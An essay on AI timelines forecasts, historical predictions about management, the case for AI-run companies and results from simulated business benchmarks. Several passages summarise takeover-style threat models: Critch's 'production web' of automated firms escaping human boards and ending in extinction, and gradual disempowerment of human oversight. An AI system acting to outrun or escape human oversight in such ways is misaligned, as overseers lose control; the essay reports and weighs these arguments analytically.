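The best objection to the shortest forecasts is that AI which excels at AI research may not quickly become expert in everything else. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that the AI Futures Project treats general expertise as one more milestone that AI research will reach. People with longer timelines usually dispute this, because they think AI will need data from fields where collecting it is slow. METR studied only AI research, so its report gives them no reason to change their minds. The objection seems correct, and it matters a great deal for whether AI will soon manage companies.

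Tadepalli also doubts the large productivity gains that Anthropic's staff report. Tadepalli calculates that if AI really made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade, the median answer was to give up 40% of their colleagues, which Tadepalli converts into a productivity gain of only about 1.3 times. But OpenAI asked them to compare frontier AI with GPT-5.2, an older model, so the gain over having no AI must be larger. The survey is a good reason to distrust the highest figures, but it doesn't show that 1.3 is right.

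### How *AI 2027* has done so far

The scenario in *AI 2027* ends with superintelligence in late 2027, which its writers considered the single most likely year. Their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's had already moved from 2027 to 2028 by the time they published, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. People often treat the title as the prediction, but if 2027 passes without superintelligence, that will count against the scenario without refuting the forecast behind it.

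AI 2027's early predictions did well. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review, found that events were about a month behind the scenario by the end of September 2025. According to the review, these were the easiest predictions to check. They were also only a few months old, and most forecasts look good at that age.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found a larger gap, estimating that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, although most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. By July 2026, with more data, they had raised the estimate to about 75%. The score depends on the averaging method. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

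An average also hides how much the individual measures differed. AI companies' revenue was at about 80% of the predicted pace and later overtook the prediction. The speed-up of AI research by AI, which drives the scenario's takeoff, was at only 17% of the predicted pace. Nine months later, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that this speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario.

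Research may really have accelerated that much, but a measure that swings from far behind to well ahead within a year is probably also a poor one. *AI 2027* seems to have described the general direction of AI development unusually well, but there is little evidence yet on its central claim, a takeoff within a year.

Kokotajlo had also forecast well before. His 2021 blog post *What 2026 Looks Like* described the coming years one at a time. Astral Codex Ten writes that a reader who missed the publication date could take it for a slightly garbled but basically reasonable history. The post overestimated the effect of AI propaganda. Kokotajlo says it came almost entirely from intuition, which suggests that his judgment deserves more credit than any model.

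### The critic titotal and the model behind the scenario

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long criticism of the *AI 2027* timelines model. It mainly criticized one of the model's curves for time horizons, a curve to which the forecasters gave about 40% of their probability.

On this curve, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore take 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years wherever it starts. This means that AI's present ability made almost no difference to the latest possible date in that part of the forecast. Even if AI in 2025 could only have handled tasks that take a person a nanosecond, the curve would still have reached a superhuman coder before the end of 2029.

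When run backwards, the model implied that AI's help had already made AI research about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, but one of the forecasters had estimated a gain of 3% to 30%. The critic also found, and Lifland confirmed, that a widely shared graph presented as the model's prediction did not come from the model.

When titotal fitted two curves to METR's data, both fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon and the other reached only a few months. The forecast therefore depended mainly on which curve the forecasters already found plausible.

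The forecasters paid titotal a $500 bounty and later published a full reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They admitted "a few outright errors" but rejected most of the criticisms. The model's median date for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029 when they fixed every problem that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had identified. They argued that this still left a significant chance of the earlier date, and that combining intuition with a model is better than using intuition alone.

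Both sides have a point. The median moved by more than two years when someone checked the code, so it was never precise enough to support the month-by-month detail that made the scenario famous. But the forecasters published their code, paid their critic and rebuilt the model, which is more than most people who predict AI progress have done. METR's report has since made their earlier dates look more plausible, but a flawed model can still produce accurate dates, so the report doesn't show that their curve was right.

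### Forecasts from before the boom

Some much older forecasts look surprisingly good. The AI Futures Project points to people who compared the growth of computing power with the power of the human brain. Since 2001, Legg has given a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, and since 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil has said it will arrive in 2029. The roboticist Hans Moravec did worse. He predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human level by 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040.

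More careful versions of this method have recently tended to be too cautious. Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of 2050 for AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. Davidson's later model gave 2040 for AGI, but with updated figures for chips and software it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

This record supports taking growth in computing power seriously, but people tend to remember the old forecasts that now look right. Of these dates, only Moravec's first has passed, and it was wrong. Anthropic made a nearer-term prediction that "powerful AI", with roughly a Nobel Prize winner's ability in most relevant fields, would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, makes the prediction testable and explains why it will probably be wrong.

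### Managers in the 1980s

Forecasts about management are older still, and their dates have long passed. In 1958, when few companies owned a computer, Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler published *Management in the 1980's* in the Harvard Business Review. They gave the name "information technology" to the combination of computers, mathematical decision methods and programs that might one day imitate higher-level thinking.

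Leavitt and Whisler expected this technology to do to middle managers roughly what efficiency experts had done to factory workers. Specialists would design the rules, and many middle managers would carry them out for less pay and status. A few would move up into top management, which would take back control of decisions it had delegated. The company's shape would change from a pyramid to something like a football balanced on the point of a church bell.

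They were right that computers would take over much routine planning, such as scheduling production and controlling stock, and partly right about the layers of management. Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf, in *The Flattening Firm* (2006), studied more than 300 large American companies and found that the number of levels between the chief executive and the division heads fell by more than a quarter between 1986 and 1998.

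But middle management did not collapse, and the number of American managers kept growing. Control did not simply move to the top, either. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2014) found that plant managers tend to have more freedom where software gives them better information, and less where communication networks are better. Leavitt and Whisler had treated these as one technology with one effect. They had also assumed that managers who lost the routine decisions would have little left to do, but there was plenty of other work.

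### Herbert Simon's twenty years

Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, predicted in his 1960 essay *The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?* that in much less than 25 years machines would be technically capable of replacing people in every function of an organisation. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do".

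By 1985, machines were nowhere near what Simon had predicted. He had helped write some of the first AI programs, which proved theorems in logic and solved puzzles, and he expected the same methods to extend to the messy problems that executives face. But the methods worked only on small problems with clear rules, and adding more rules never gave the programs the general knowledge that ordinary business decisions require.

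Other parts of the essay have held up much better. Simon suggested that a corporate vice-president's job might be about as easy to automate as an earth-moving equipment driver's, because people's eyes, hands and ability to cope with rough ground are so hard to copy. He also distinguished what machines could do from what companies would use them for. Even if machines could do every job, he argued, companies would keep people wherever people were relatively cheap for the work, so he expected the company of 1985 to be highly automated but still full of employees.

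Simon's failed forecast shows that a leading expert with inside knowledge can be wrong by decades, which is a reason to distrust anyone's confidence, including that of AI company staff. It is a weaker reason to doubt the evidence behind today's forecasts. Simon was extrapolating from a handful of demonstrations, whereas present forecasters have years of measurements from systems that already do a large amount of paid work. That makes an error of forty years much less likely in forecasts of when AI research will be automated.

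The comparison is more worrying for the step to general expertise. Forecasters again see machines excel at proofs and programs, which are easy to check, and expect them to master less tidy work soon afterwards. Today's AI has far more general knowledge than Simon's programs had, so the step may well be shorter this time, but we cannot tell from the data on AI research how much shorter.

Leavitt and Whisler's mistake is relevant to what companies do once they have a capable machine, which neither the AI Futures Model nor Kwa's model covers. Both leave out feedback from the wider economy. In the AI Futures Model, an AI that could automate all white-collar work counts as a milestone even if no employer has yet used it to replace anyone.

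## Why would machines manage companies better than people?

The best-known case for AI managers is that AI is software, so a company can copy it. This case does not require AI to be cleverer than a good human manager. *What fully automated firms will look like* (Patel, 2025) explores how copying would help such firms. The essay, which Patel developed with the AI researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, assumes that AI can do basically anything a person can. Patel thinks there is a 25% chance that it roughly describes how these firms will work.

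### Copying people and teams

A company with one excellent engineer has no quick way to get a second. If the engineer were an AI, the company could make thousands of copies, each with the original's skills and judgment. It could also afford to train the AI far more thoroughly than it could a person. Spending $10 million to teach an AI to run grocery shops would be absurd for one shop, but for a chain of 10,000 it comes to $1,000 a shop.

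Patel thinks companies would also copy whole teams. If a few people with complementary skills built something as successful as early SpaceX, copies of that team could work on a thousand other projects at once.

Copying might change management most of all. Patel estimates that Google has about 200,000 employees, including 30,000 middle managers, and suggests replacing all of those managers with copies of an AI version of the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Human managers sometimes protect their own careers or budgets even when this hurts the company, which economists call a principal-agent problem. Copies of one AI would presumably all have the same goals.

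But if that thing is wrong, they will all be wrong. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* warns that when identical agents fail at the same time, the failure can look just like agreement. Suppose ten managers check a contract, and each has a 10% chance of missing a flaw. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If they are copies that always make the same mistakes, the chance is still 10%. A company could have different models check each other's work, but it would lose some of the easy coordination that made copies attractive.

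Patel also expects the principal-agent problem to get worse between shareholders and the AI in charge, because the AI would know everything about the company and the shareholders would know almost nothing.

### A chief executive who can attend to everything

A human chief executive learns about a large company from filtered reports, dashboards and meetings. Patel imagines a central AI, "mega-Sundar", that sends out specialised copies of itself and takes in what they see, down to individual customer conversations and engineering decisions. It could attend to more if Google gave it more chips. Patel thinks running this one AI could be worth $100 billion a year to Google.

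Most of Mega-Sundar's cost would have to be recovered through better decisions, because the savings on salaries would be too small. Thirty thousand managers on the median American pay for general and operations managers would cost about $3.2 billion a year, or $16 billion at five times that pay.

The classic objection to running things from the centre comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place" and belongs to people scattered across the economy. A shipper makes a living by knowing which cargo ships will sail half empty, and somebody in a factory knows which machine is idle. Statistics can't carry this knowledge to a central planner, because compiling them lumps together things that differ in ways that might matter. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot"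 should make the decisions that depend on this knowledge, and that he could learn most of what he needed to know about the rest of the economy from prices.

Hayek had national economic planning in mind, but large companies have a similar problem. AI weakens the objection because a central AI could read the original conversations and records instead of statistics, and a copy of it could work in every shop. Neither helps with things that nobody records. For example, a shop manager may know that one supplier's driver will do a favour in an emergency, or that two of the staff should never share a shift.

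Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, work out when central control pays. In their model, a head office oversees N cafés but has the capacity to coordinate only K of them. Coordination makes a café manager's efforts λ times as valuable (this λ has nothing to do with the one in the equations for AI research). A manager working without head office could achieve a fraction α of the efforts' normal value. If head office can acquire the managers' local knowledge, central control is sure to create more value when:

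λ > (N/K) · (1 + α · (N+1)/(N−1))

With 100 cafés and an α of 0.5, a head office that can handle only 25 cafés justifies central control only if coordination makes the managers' efforts about six times as valuable. If AI lets head office handle all 100, 1.5 times is enough. But if head office can't acquire the local knowledge, then in the model, control is better left with the managers, as Hayek would have expected. Cafés that share little except a logo would gain almost nothing from coordination, so more computing power would not justify central control.

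Some companies moved decisions from shops to headquarters long before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its shops to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and managers at headquarters decided what each shop would stock. Shops still had their own managers, but those managers made fewer decisions.

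Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people may keep an advantage in reading faces and voices and in rare situations, where AI has little data to learn from. They expect this advantage to shrink as AI improves.

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb thinks knowledge could also flow the other way. He points out that a franchise's head office has plenty of unspoken knowledge of its own, about marketing and supply chains, while the local shops mostly follow a manual. With a good enough AI, an independent restaurant could forecast demand and manage its stock as well as a chain. This seems about as plausible as the centralised version, and it would leave many small owners running their own businesses with AI as an adviser.

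To manage a company, an AI needs to know how it works. Vernon (2024) points out in *Integrating AI Agents into Companies* that companies rarely write this down, because asking a colleague is usually easier. An AI that has to wait for a colleague's answer loses its main advantage, speed. Vernon suggests getting AI to help write everything down, and replacing most human approvals with written standards that the AI can check for itself. A new company can do this from the start, whereas an old one has to change habits that mostly work.

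### Copying firms that work

People take years to learn a job, and much of what they know leaves with them when they quit. In Patel's firm, AI copies could pass on what they learn through written summaries, direct exchange of internal data, or changes to the central AI's weights. What one copy learned in one shop could reach every other shop the same day.

Patel's firm could also copy itself. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who explains that excellent companies rarely manage this now because they consist of people. A new branch gets the brand and the handbook, but not the staff who made the original successful. If the whole company were software, an investor who admired Elon Musk's talent for building hardware companies could give 100 AI versions of Musk $100 million each and set them to work in 100 industries.

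Knowing which firms to copy is harder, because profits depend partly on luck. Suppose a new strategy raises a company's profit margin by 2 percentage points on average, while luck typically moves the margin up or down by 10 points in any one year. After n years, the random error in the average is 10/√n points. It would therefore take 100 years to reduce the error to 1 point, half the size of the gain, and make the gain fairly clear. A brilliant strategist might choose a better strategy to begin with, but could not confirm it much sooner from the same results.

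Copies help a lot with decisions that a company makes many times. If 100 shops try the strategy and their luck is independent, one year is enough to test it. But a company may have to decide only once whether to buy its largest rival. Even 100 copied companies would not provide 100 independent tests if the same recession hit them all. Patel accepts that a company's internal plans can stop matching reality, and that profits and losses have to correct them, however slowly.

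Patel says these collective advantages have nothing to do with raw intelligence. That is true of most of them, but some of what mega-Sundar is supposed to do does depend on it.

| Advantage | AI it requires | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Copying skilled workers and teams | Human-level | Copies share the same errors |
| Attending to every part of a company | Human-level to read and check everything; probably superhuman to combine it all in one plan | Nobody records some of the knowledge |
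| Pooling what copies learn | Human-level if they share written notes; direct merging also needs better techniques | One copy's false lesson can reach all of them |
| Replicating successful firms | Human-level | Success may have been luck |
| Simulating years of strategy, including how regulators and rivals would respond | Superhuman | Results take years to check |

Most entries in the table require only human-level AI, so the case for AI managers holds even if a takeoff stops short of superintelligence. But "human-level" here means matching good managers at the whole job, including the parts that are hard to test. Copying an AI that falls short of this would give a company thousands of mediocre managers.

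### An AI chief executive for OpenAI

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said "shame on me" if OpenAI is not the first big company with an AI chief executive. He was speaking to the economist Tyler Cowen in *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025). As a thought experiment, Altman asks what would have to change for an AI to run OpenAI much better than he does. He thinks this will clearly happen someday but gave no date. He did expect AI to do 85% of the work of running a significant OpenAI division within a few years.

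Altman sells AI, so his confidence is weak evidence, but his remarks about obstacles are more useful. At the time, OpenAI was still a long way from replacing Slack, its office messaging system, with AI agents that settle routine matters among themselves. Altman suspected that the models were nearly good enough and that OpenAI hadn't tried because people get stuck in their ways. If habit delays adoption even at OpenAI, it will presumably do the same at an insurance company.

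Cowen objected that a chief executive's public role is becoming more important. Altman offered to keep that role himself while the AI made the decisions. He also said that people trust other people far more than they trust AI, even when this is irrational. Society might therefore take much longer to get comfortable with AI decisions, he said, than AI takes to get good at making them.

A chief executive's work also depends on trust. A commenter on *A model of the final phase*, an online post about AIs becoming the real chief executives of the companies that build them, says that chief executives have to be persuasive and may need to know the habits of particular subordinates and customers. The commenter expects AI to become persuasive enough fairly soon. But a bank may lend to a struggling company because the person running it has dealt honestly with the bank for twenty years, and a new AI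 has no such history, however clever it is. Unusual skill at bargaining might even make an AI harder to trust, since the other side would wonder what they had missed.

Being easy to copy also has both advantages and drawbacks for AI in negotiations. Rivals who can buy access to the same model can practise against it a thousand times before the real meeting. But AI could earn trust faster than a person, because good conduct by any copy is evidence about all the others. For the same reason, one dishonest copy would damage the reputation of them all.

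### How much is better management worth?

These advantages matter only if better management makes a large difference to a company's results. The best evidence that management can matter this much is an experiment in Indian cotton-weaving factories, described in *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013). The researchers gave a random selection of plants free help from management consultants. The experiment involved 28 plants in 17 firms, according to a 2018 World Bank summary by Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues.

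The comparison plants received only a diagnosis of their problems, while the others also received help fixing them, such as holding daily quality meetings and defining who was responsible for what. Productivity at the plants that got this help rose by 17% in the first year. Innovation Growth Lab reports that quality defects fell by about a third and inventory by about a sixth, while output rose by 9.4%. Annual profit went up by about $325,000. The consultants said they would normally have charged around $250,000, so even at full price the help would have paid for itself in less than a year.

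Nine years after the experiment, Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues found that the plants had dropped about half of the new practices but were still clearly better managed than the comparison plants (*Do Management Interventions Last?*, 2020).

The experiment compared badly run factories with factories that followed ordinary good practice, and people ran both. Most of the plants started without basic quality and stock control procedures that factories in richer countries had used for decades. We therefore can't infer much from the 17% about how much an AI could add to a company that people already run well. The consultants also only gave advice. An AI that gave the same advice cheaply to millions of badly run businesses might do a lot of good without managing any of them.

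The follow-up adds to the case for AI managers. Two of the most common reasons for dropping a practice were that a manager had left and that directors had too little time. An AI manager would not resign, and a company could give it more time by buying more computing power.

### The argument from competition

Owners who dislike the idea of AI managers might adopt them anyway for fear of losing to rivals. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

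1. AI-run companies decide faster and cost less.
2. They therefore win customers and investment from companies that people run.
3. Those companies must then hand over to AI too, or shrink.
4. AI therefore displaces human managers, even where nobody wants it to.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch illustrated this with a story about a "production web" in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021). In the story, technology companies sell a "management assistant" that studies a business's cash flows and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. It can direct staff, and even settle conflicts, with little help from managers. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies do business faster with each other than with anyone else, and eventually form an economy of their own that human boards cannot follow.

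Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks automating to keep up. The ending is the same each time because competition pushes companies towards automation whoever goes first, so persuading one company to hold back would change little. Every version ends in human extinction, but that outcome also requires the companies to eventually stop serving people. Managers could lose their jobs even if companies kept serving people.

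In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about the whole of society. They expect close human oversight to become a serious handicap, and investors to prefer companies that can expand by copying AI instead of training people. Employers must also pay taxes and meet legal requirements for human workers, but face few equivalent costs for AI.

A simple example shows how competition can produce a result that no owner wants. Two rival shops each make $100,000 a year with human managers. If one switches to AI, it makes $120,000 and the other makes $40,000. If both switch, they compete so hard that each makes $80,000. Each owner does better by switching, whatever the other does, so both switch and end up $20,000 worse off, while their customers get lower prices. The reasoning holds for this example, but real markets may not work this way.

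Fast decisions are worth a lot in financial trading, where prices change by the second, but a housebuilder that makes every decision in a minute still has to wait for planning permission and for concrete to set. The savings on salaries are also modest. If a shop with $10 million in sales replaced a manager on the median salary of $105,770 with a free AI, it would save about 1% of sales. That could be a large part of a grocer's profit, but a rival that kept its manager could still survive. To drive out companies run by people, AI-run companies would have to make much better decisions as well as cheaper ones. Only tests in which AI runs a business can show whether its decisions are that much better.

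Even a company with much better management may not win its market. Before the Indian experiment, competition had not driven the badly managed firms out of business. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues suggest that well-managed firms had trouble expanding because their owners had limited time to manage. Lack of information also kept firms from adopting better practices, and nine years later few of the practices had spread to other firms, though many had spread within firms. This is good evidence against assuming that competition works quickly. But copyable AI managers would remove the shortage of managers' time, so well-run companies might take over their markets much faster than they do now.

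How quickly AI-run companies displaced their rivals would depend on the size of their advantage. Suppose they start with 1% of a market and their sales grow by 10% a year relative to their rivals'. They would take 48 years to reach half the market, or 11 years if the rate were 50%. Rapid displacement would therefore require either a huge advantage or existing companies switching to AI management before they lose their customers. Patents, licences and loyal customers would protect some companies for longer.

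Existing companies may well switch early if they can buy the same AI as everyone else, but then much of the benefit could cancel out. If every retailer has an equally good AI to set its prices, none of them gains an edge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that machines can also make the world more complicated for each other, so that each needs to improve just to keep up. Altman expects profit margins on most goods and services to fall dramatically. Customers would still benefit from less waste and fewer defects, but AI management might not bring owners lasting extra profits.

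Managers would lose their jobs even if AI made no company richer, because a company that went back to human managers while its rivals kept their AI would fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues add that employers may stop training people for jobs they expect AI to take. If companies stop developing young managers now, they might have few good ones left to compare with the AI in ten years.

People could also act together to stop the process. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for modelling only the feedback that speeds up the loss of human control and leaving out the resistance that could slow it. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but they argue that companies that profit from AI will spend some of their growing wealth on influencing governments and public opinion.

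Jedlička's objection is probably right about the early years. Managers are numerous, well paid and well connected, and companies run by AI would at first have little political power. Resistance would be harder to sustain when countries compete with each other. In one version of Critch's story, some governments relax their rules to attract automated companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. A national law can stop only that country's own companies from competing in this way.

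## How do AI systems perform in simulated companies?

The best AI models can run a simulated company at a profit, but not reliably. In one of the most detailed tests so far, only three of 16 models ever finished with more money than they started with, and all three went bankrupt in at least one other attempt. A simple program with fixed rules earned more than any of them, although it had some unfair advantages.

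### A software company run for 500 days

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts AI agents in charge of NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software by subscription. The company starts with $1 million and no customers. The agent's goal is to have as much cash as possible after 500 simulated days, and the run stops early if cash falls below zero.

Each simulated week, the agent can use 34 tools without limit. The tools let it set prices, buy advertising, fund research, add computing capacity, negotiate with large customers and post on social media, among other things. It can also search the company's database and write its own programs to analyse the results.

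Customers belong to 26 groups, some of which the agent can discover only by paying for market research. Every customer has a minimum quality that they will accept at a given price:

required quality = q_min + (q_max − q_min) · ψ

Here q_min and q_max are the lowest and highest standards the customer might apply, and ψ (psi) rises with the price as a share of the most the customer would ever pay. For example, a customer with a q_min of 40 and a q_max of 80 requires a quality of 60 when ψ is 0.5, and subscribes only if the product seems at least that good. The agent can't see any of these numbers, so it has to infer them from who subscribes, who cancels and what people complain about.

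The agent spends money immediately but earns it back later. Customers pay every 30 days, research takes days or weeks, and bad service eventually leads to cancellations and a worse reputation. Spending also has diminishing returns. When the agent pays for improvements aimed at one customer group, the gain is proportional to ln(1 + x/5,000), where x is daily spending in dollars. Spending $15,000 a day achieves only twice as much as spending $5,000, and achieving three times as much takes $35,000.

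Competitors make this harder by copying NovaMind's improvements. When they respond to general improvements in the product, customers' expectations can rise by 20% to 50% of the improvement NovaMind has built up. Competitors are slower to match improvements aimed at a particular group of customers.

### Three models that made money

Each model ran the company three times. These are some of the results:

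| Who ran the company | Final cash in the best run | Runs that ended in bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | $15.8 million | Not reported |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $71,000 | 1 of 3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0 | 3 of 3 |

An owner who left the $1 million in the bank would have ended up richer than with any of the 13 other models.

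A model's best run also overstates how well it would do for a real owner, who gets only one try. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in one run and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each failed once, after about 385 and 134 days respectively, judging by their average survival times. Three runs are far too few to measure the risk of bankruptcy, since one bankruptcy in three is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

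The more successful models spent more than they earned at first. In Claude Fable 5's best run, cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 as the agent paid for advertising, product development and computing capacity. It then kept changing its plans until late in the run. Claude Opus 4.7 cut spending early to protect its cash but still lost most of it.

Better models also distinguished more between groups of customers. Claude Fable 5 directed 88% of its development spending at particular groups, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 11% for Grok 4.20. On day 231, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a program that sorted customers by plan and sign-up date. Among customers who had joined early, about 3% of those on one plan were cancelling, compared with 71% on another. The program used these rates to predict the next week's income.

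Chen and colleagues also found that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 forecast their cash more accurately than three weak models, chose better advertising channels and used the word "if" more often in their notes, which is a crude measure of planning. A comparison of five models can't show which of these habits caused the success, but it does suggest that the two models succeeded partly through skill at running the business rather than luck alone.

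Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better in a version of the test without competitors, so a lot of the difficulty seems to come from keeping up with a changing market. In another version, which lasted 50 days, no model finished above its starting cash. Chen and colleagues conclude that models are weak even at short-term goals, but this is less clear, because customers pay only every 30 days and even the best run in the longer test was well below $1 million on day 50. The best 50-day plan might have been to spend almost nothing. A 50-day result for the rule-based program would help to show whether a profit was possible, but the researchers don't report one.

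### Why a simple program won

The rule-based program uses no AI model while it runs. The winning version charges $12, $25 and $55 a month for its three plans. It spends $6,000 a day improving the product for a single customer group and, from day 20, $750 a day advertising to that group. It adjusts computing capacity to demand and stops most optional spending if cash falls to $100,000. It never negotiates with large customers or does market research.

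This comparison is unfair to the AI models in two ways. First, the researchers tried 24 versions of the program and reported the best one. They ran all 24 with the same random seed (the number that fixes the simulator's chance events) as the models, so the best version may owe some of its success to that particular sequence of events. Second, the program always advertises on the best channel for its chosen group because it can read the simulator's table of how well each channel works. The models had to work out which channels were best from sales data.

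A fairer test would choose the rules on some seeds and try them on others, and would let the models practise first. Still, the program shows that a company could make $15.8 million by concentrating on one group of customers and sticking to a plan. No model found a strategy as good, despite having many more options. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result in a different simulated marketplace, where the best model did substantially worse than strategies that people had designed.

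Chen and colleagues estimate that a company could finish with as much as $2.2 billion, about 174 times the best AI result. They present this as a loose estimate, not a strategy that anyone has carried out. They added up what all 26 customer groups could pay, subtracted costs, and then roughly halved the total to allow for delays and other problems.

The plan behind the estimate would probably bankrupt the company at once. It calls for spending an average of about $850,000 a day on improvements for particular groups, but counts no subscription income before day 30. A company with $1 million could cover that for little more than a day. It would have to fund its growth from its earnings, so the true maximum could be far below $2.2 billion. The models clearly have room to improve, but we can't tell how much.

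Scores also depend heavily on the software around the model. The researchers' own software clears the agent's history at the start of each week and keeps only its instructions and a file of its notes. When they instead ran Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, two widely used coding tools, both models took fewer actions per simulated day and made less money. The researchers suspect the cause was the tools' built-in instructions, which were written for programming. Better software might therefore raise the scores of existing models.

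The ranking is unstable. In earlier results, on the June 2026 project page for *CEO-Bench*, GPT-5.5 finished its best run with more than $1 million, but its figure in the later results is about $33,000. One of the three Claude Fable 5 runs in the June results stopped because the model refused a request, and in the other two, Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes had to step in after refusals. Small differences in score are therefore a poor basis for choosing a model to manage a company.

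### Bad clients and broken rules

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to supervising people. An agent runs a start-up for a simulated year with $200,000 and eight employees. It accepts contracts from six clients and decides who works on each one. Employees get a raise whenever they finish a task, so the company needs better-paid contracts over time.

About a third of the clients are traps. After the agent accepts one of their contracts, the work at least triples, and the company will almost certainly miss the deadline. The agent has to notice which clients keep causing failures and write this down, because it can see only its last 20 turns and its own notes.

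Only three of 12 models consistently finished with more than the $200,000 they started with. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $1.27 million, GLM-5 with $1.21 million and GPT-5.4 with somewhat over $1 million. Seven models lost money on average.

The agents were told in their instructions that some clients were unreliable, but in about two-thirds of runs the agent listed no clients to avoid in its notes. Half of the models accepted trap contracts more often than they would have by choosing at random. Grok 4.20 wrote that it had only a month of money left, then took a job from a client whose contracts had always failed.

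Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked out a sensible rule, to do one task at a time, but accepted four on the next turn. He et al. describe this as a gap between reasoning and execution. But the instructions told agents to run several tasks at once when possible, so the model may have been following bad advice.

These results date from April 2026, and newer models may well do better. The mistakes are worrying because they have little to do with intelligence. A company would struggle to rely on a manager who discovers the right policy and then ignores it.

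### How fast are the scores rising?

The best record of improvement comes from a simpler business. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives an agent $500, a vending machine in San Francisco and a simulated year to make money. The agent finds suppliers online, bargains with them by email, sets prices and restocks the machine. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and others go out of business.

The following scores are averages over five or six runs, rounded to the nearest $100. They come from the September 2026 leaderboard and, for newer models, from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

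| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,400 |

Andon Labs fitted a straight line through the record-setting models and found that the best score has risen by about $822 a month. It also estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page. GPT-6 Astra makes about a quarter of that. At the present rate, the best model would take almost five more years to reach $63,000, though a straight line is a poor guide over such a long period. The $63,000 is also a calculation, so real people might not do this well.

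Newer models do not always perform better. Claude Opus 5.5 earned less than Claude Opus 5, which earned only slightly more than Claude Opus 4.7. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The model placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly.

The models also rank differently from one test to another. Claude Fable 5 leads CEO-Bench, but Chen and colleagues report that its average on Vending-Bench 2 is only about $5,700. Claude Opus 4.7 makes almost twice as much from the vending machine, yet its best run at NovaMind ended with $71,000. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), by Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, six AI agents run the farms, roasters and shops of a simulated coffee supply chain. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earns the most there, slightly more than GPT-6 Astra. If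 these tests all measured a general ability to manage, we would expect their rankings to be more similar.

CEO-Bench can't yet show how fast AI systems are improving. Its published results don't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, and three runs per model are too few to separate progress from luck.

### How people compare

CEO-Bench and YC-Bench report no results for human players, so we don't know whether an experienced chief executive would do better than the models. In the few comparisons that exist elsewhere, AI mostly did better than people.

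*FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models each run a simulated football club for 20 years. The manager trades players, negotiates contracts, invests in facilities and answers to a board that can fire it. All 15 models reached the end in every run. Of six first-time human players, four failed before the end, and the best finished at the bottom of the models' ranking.

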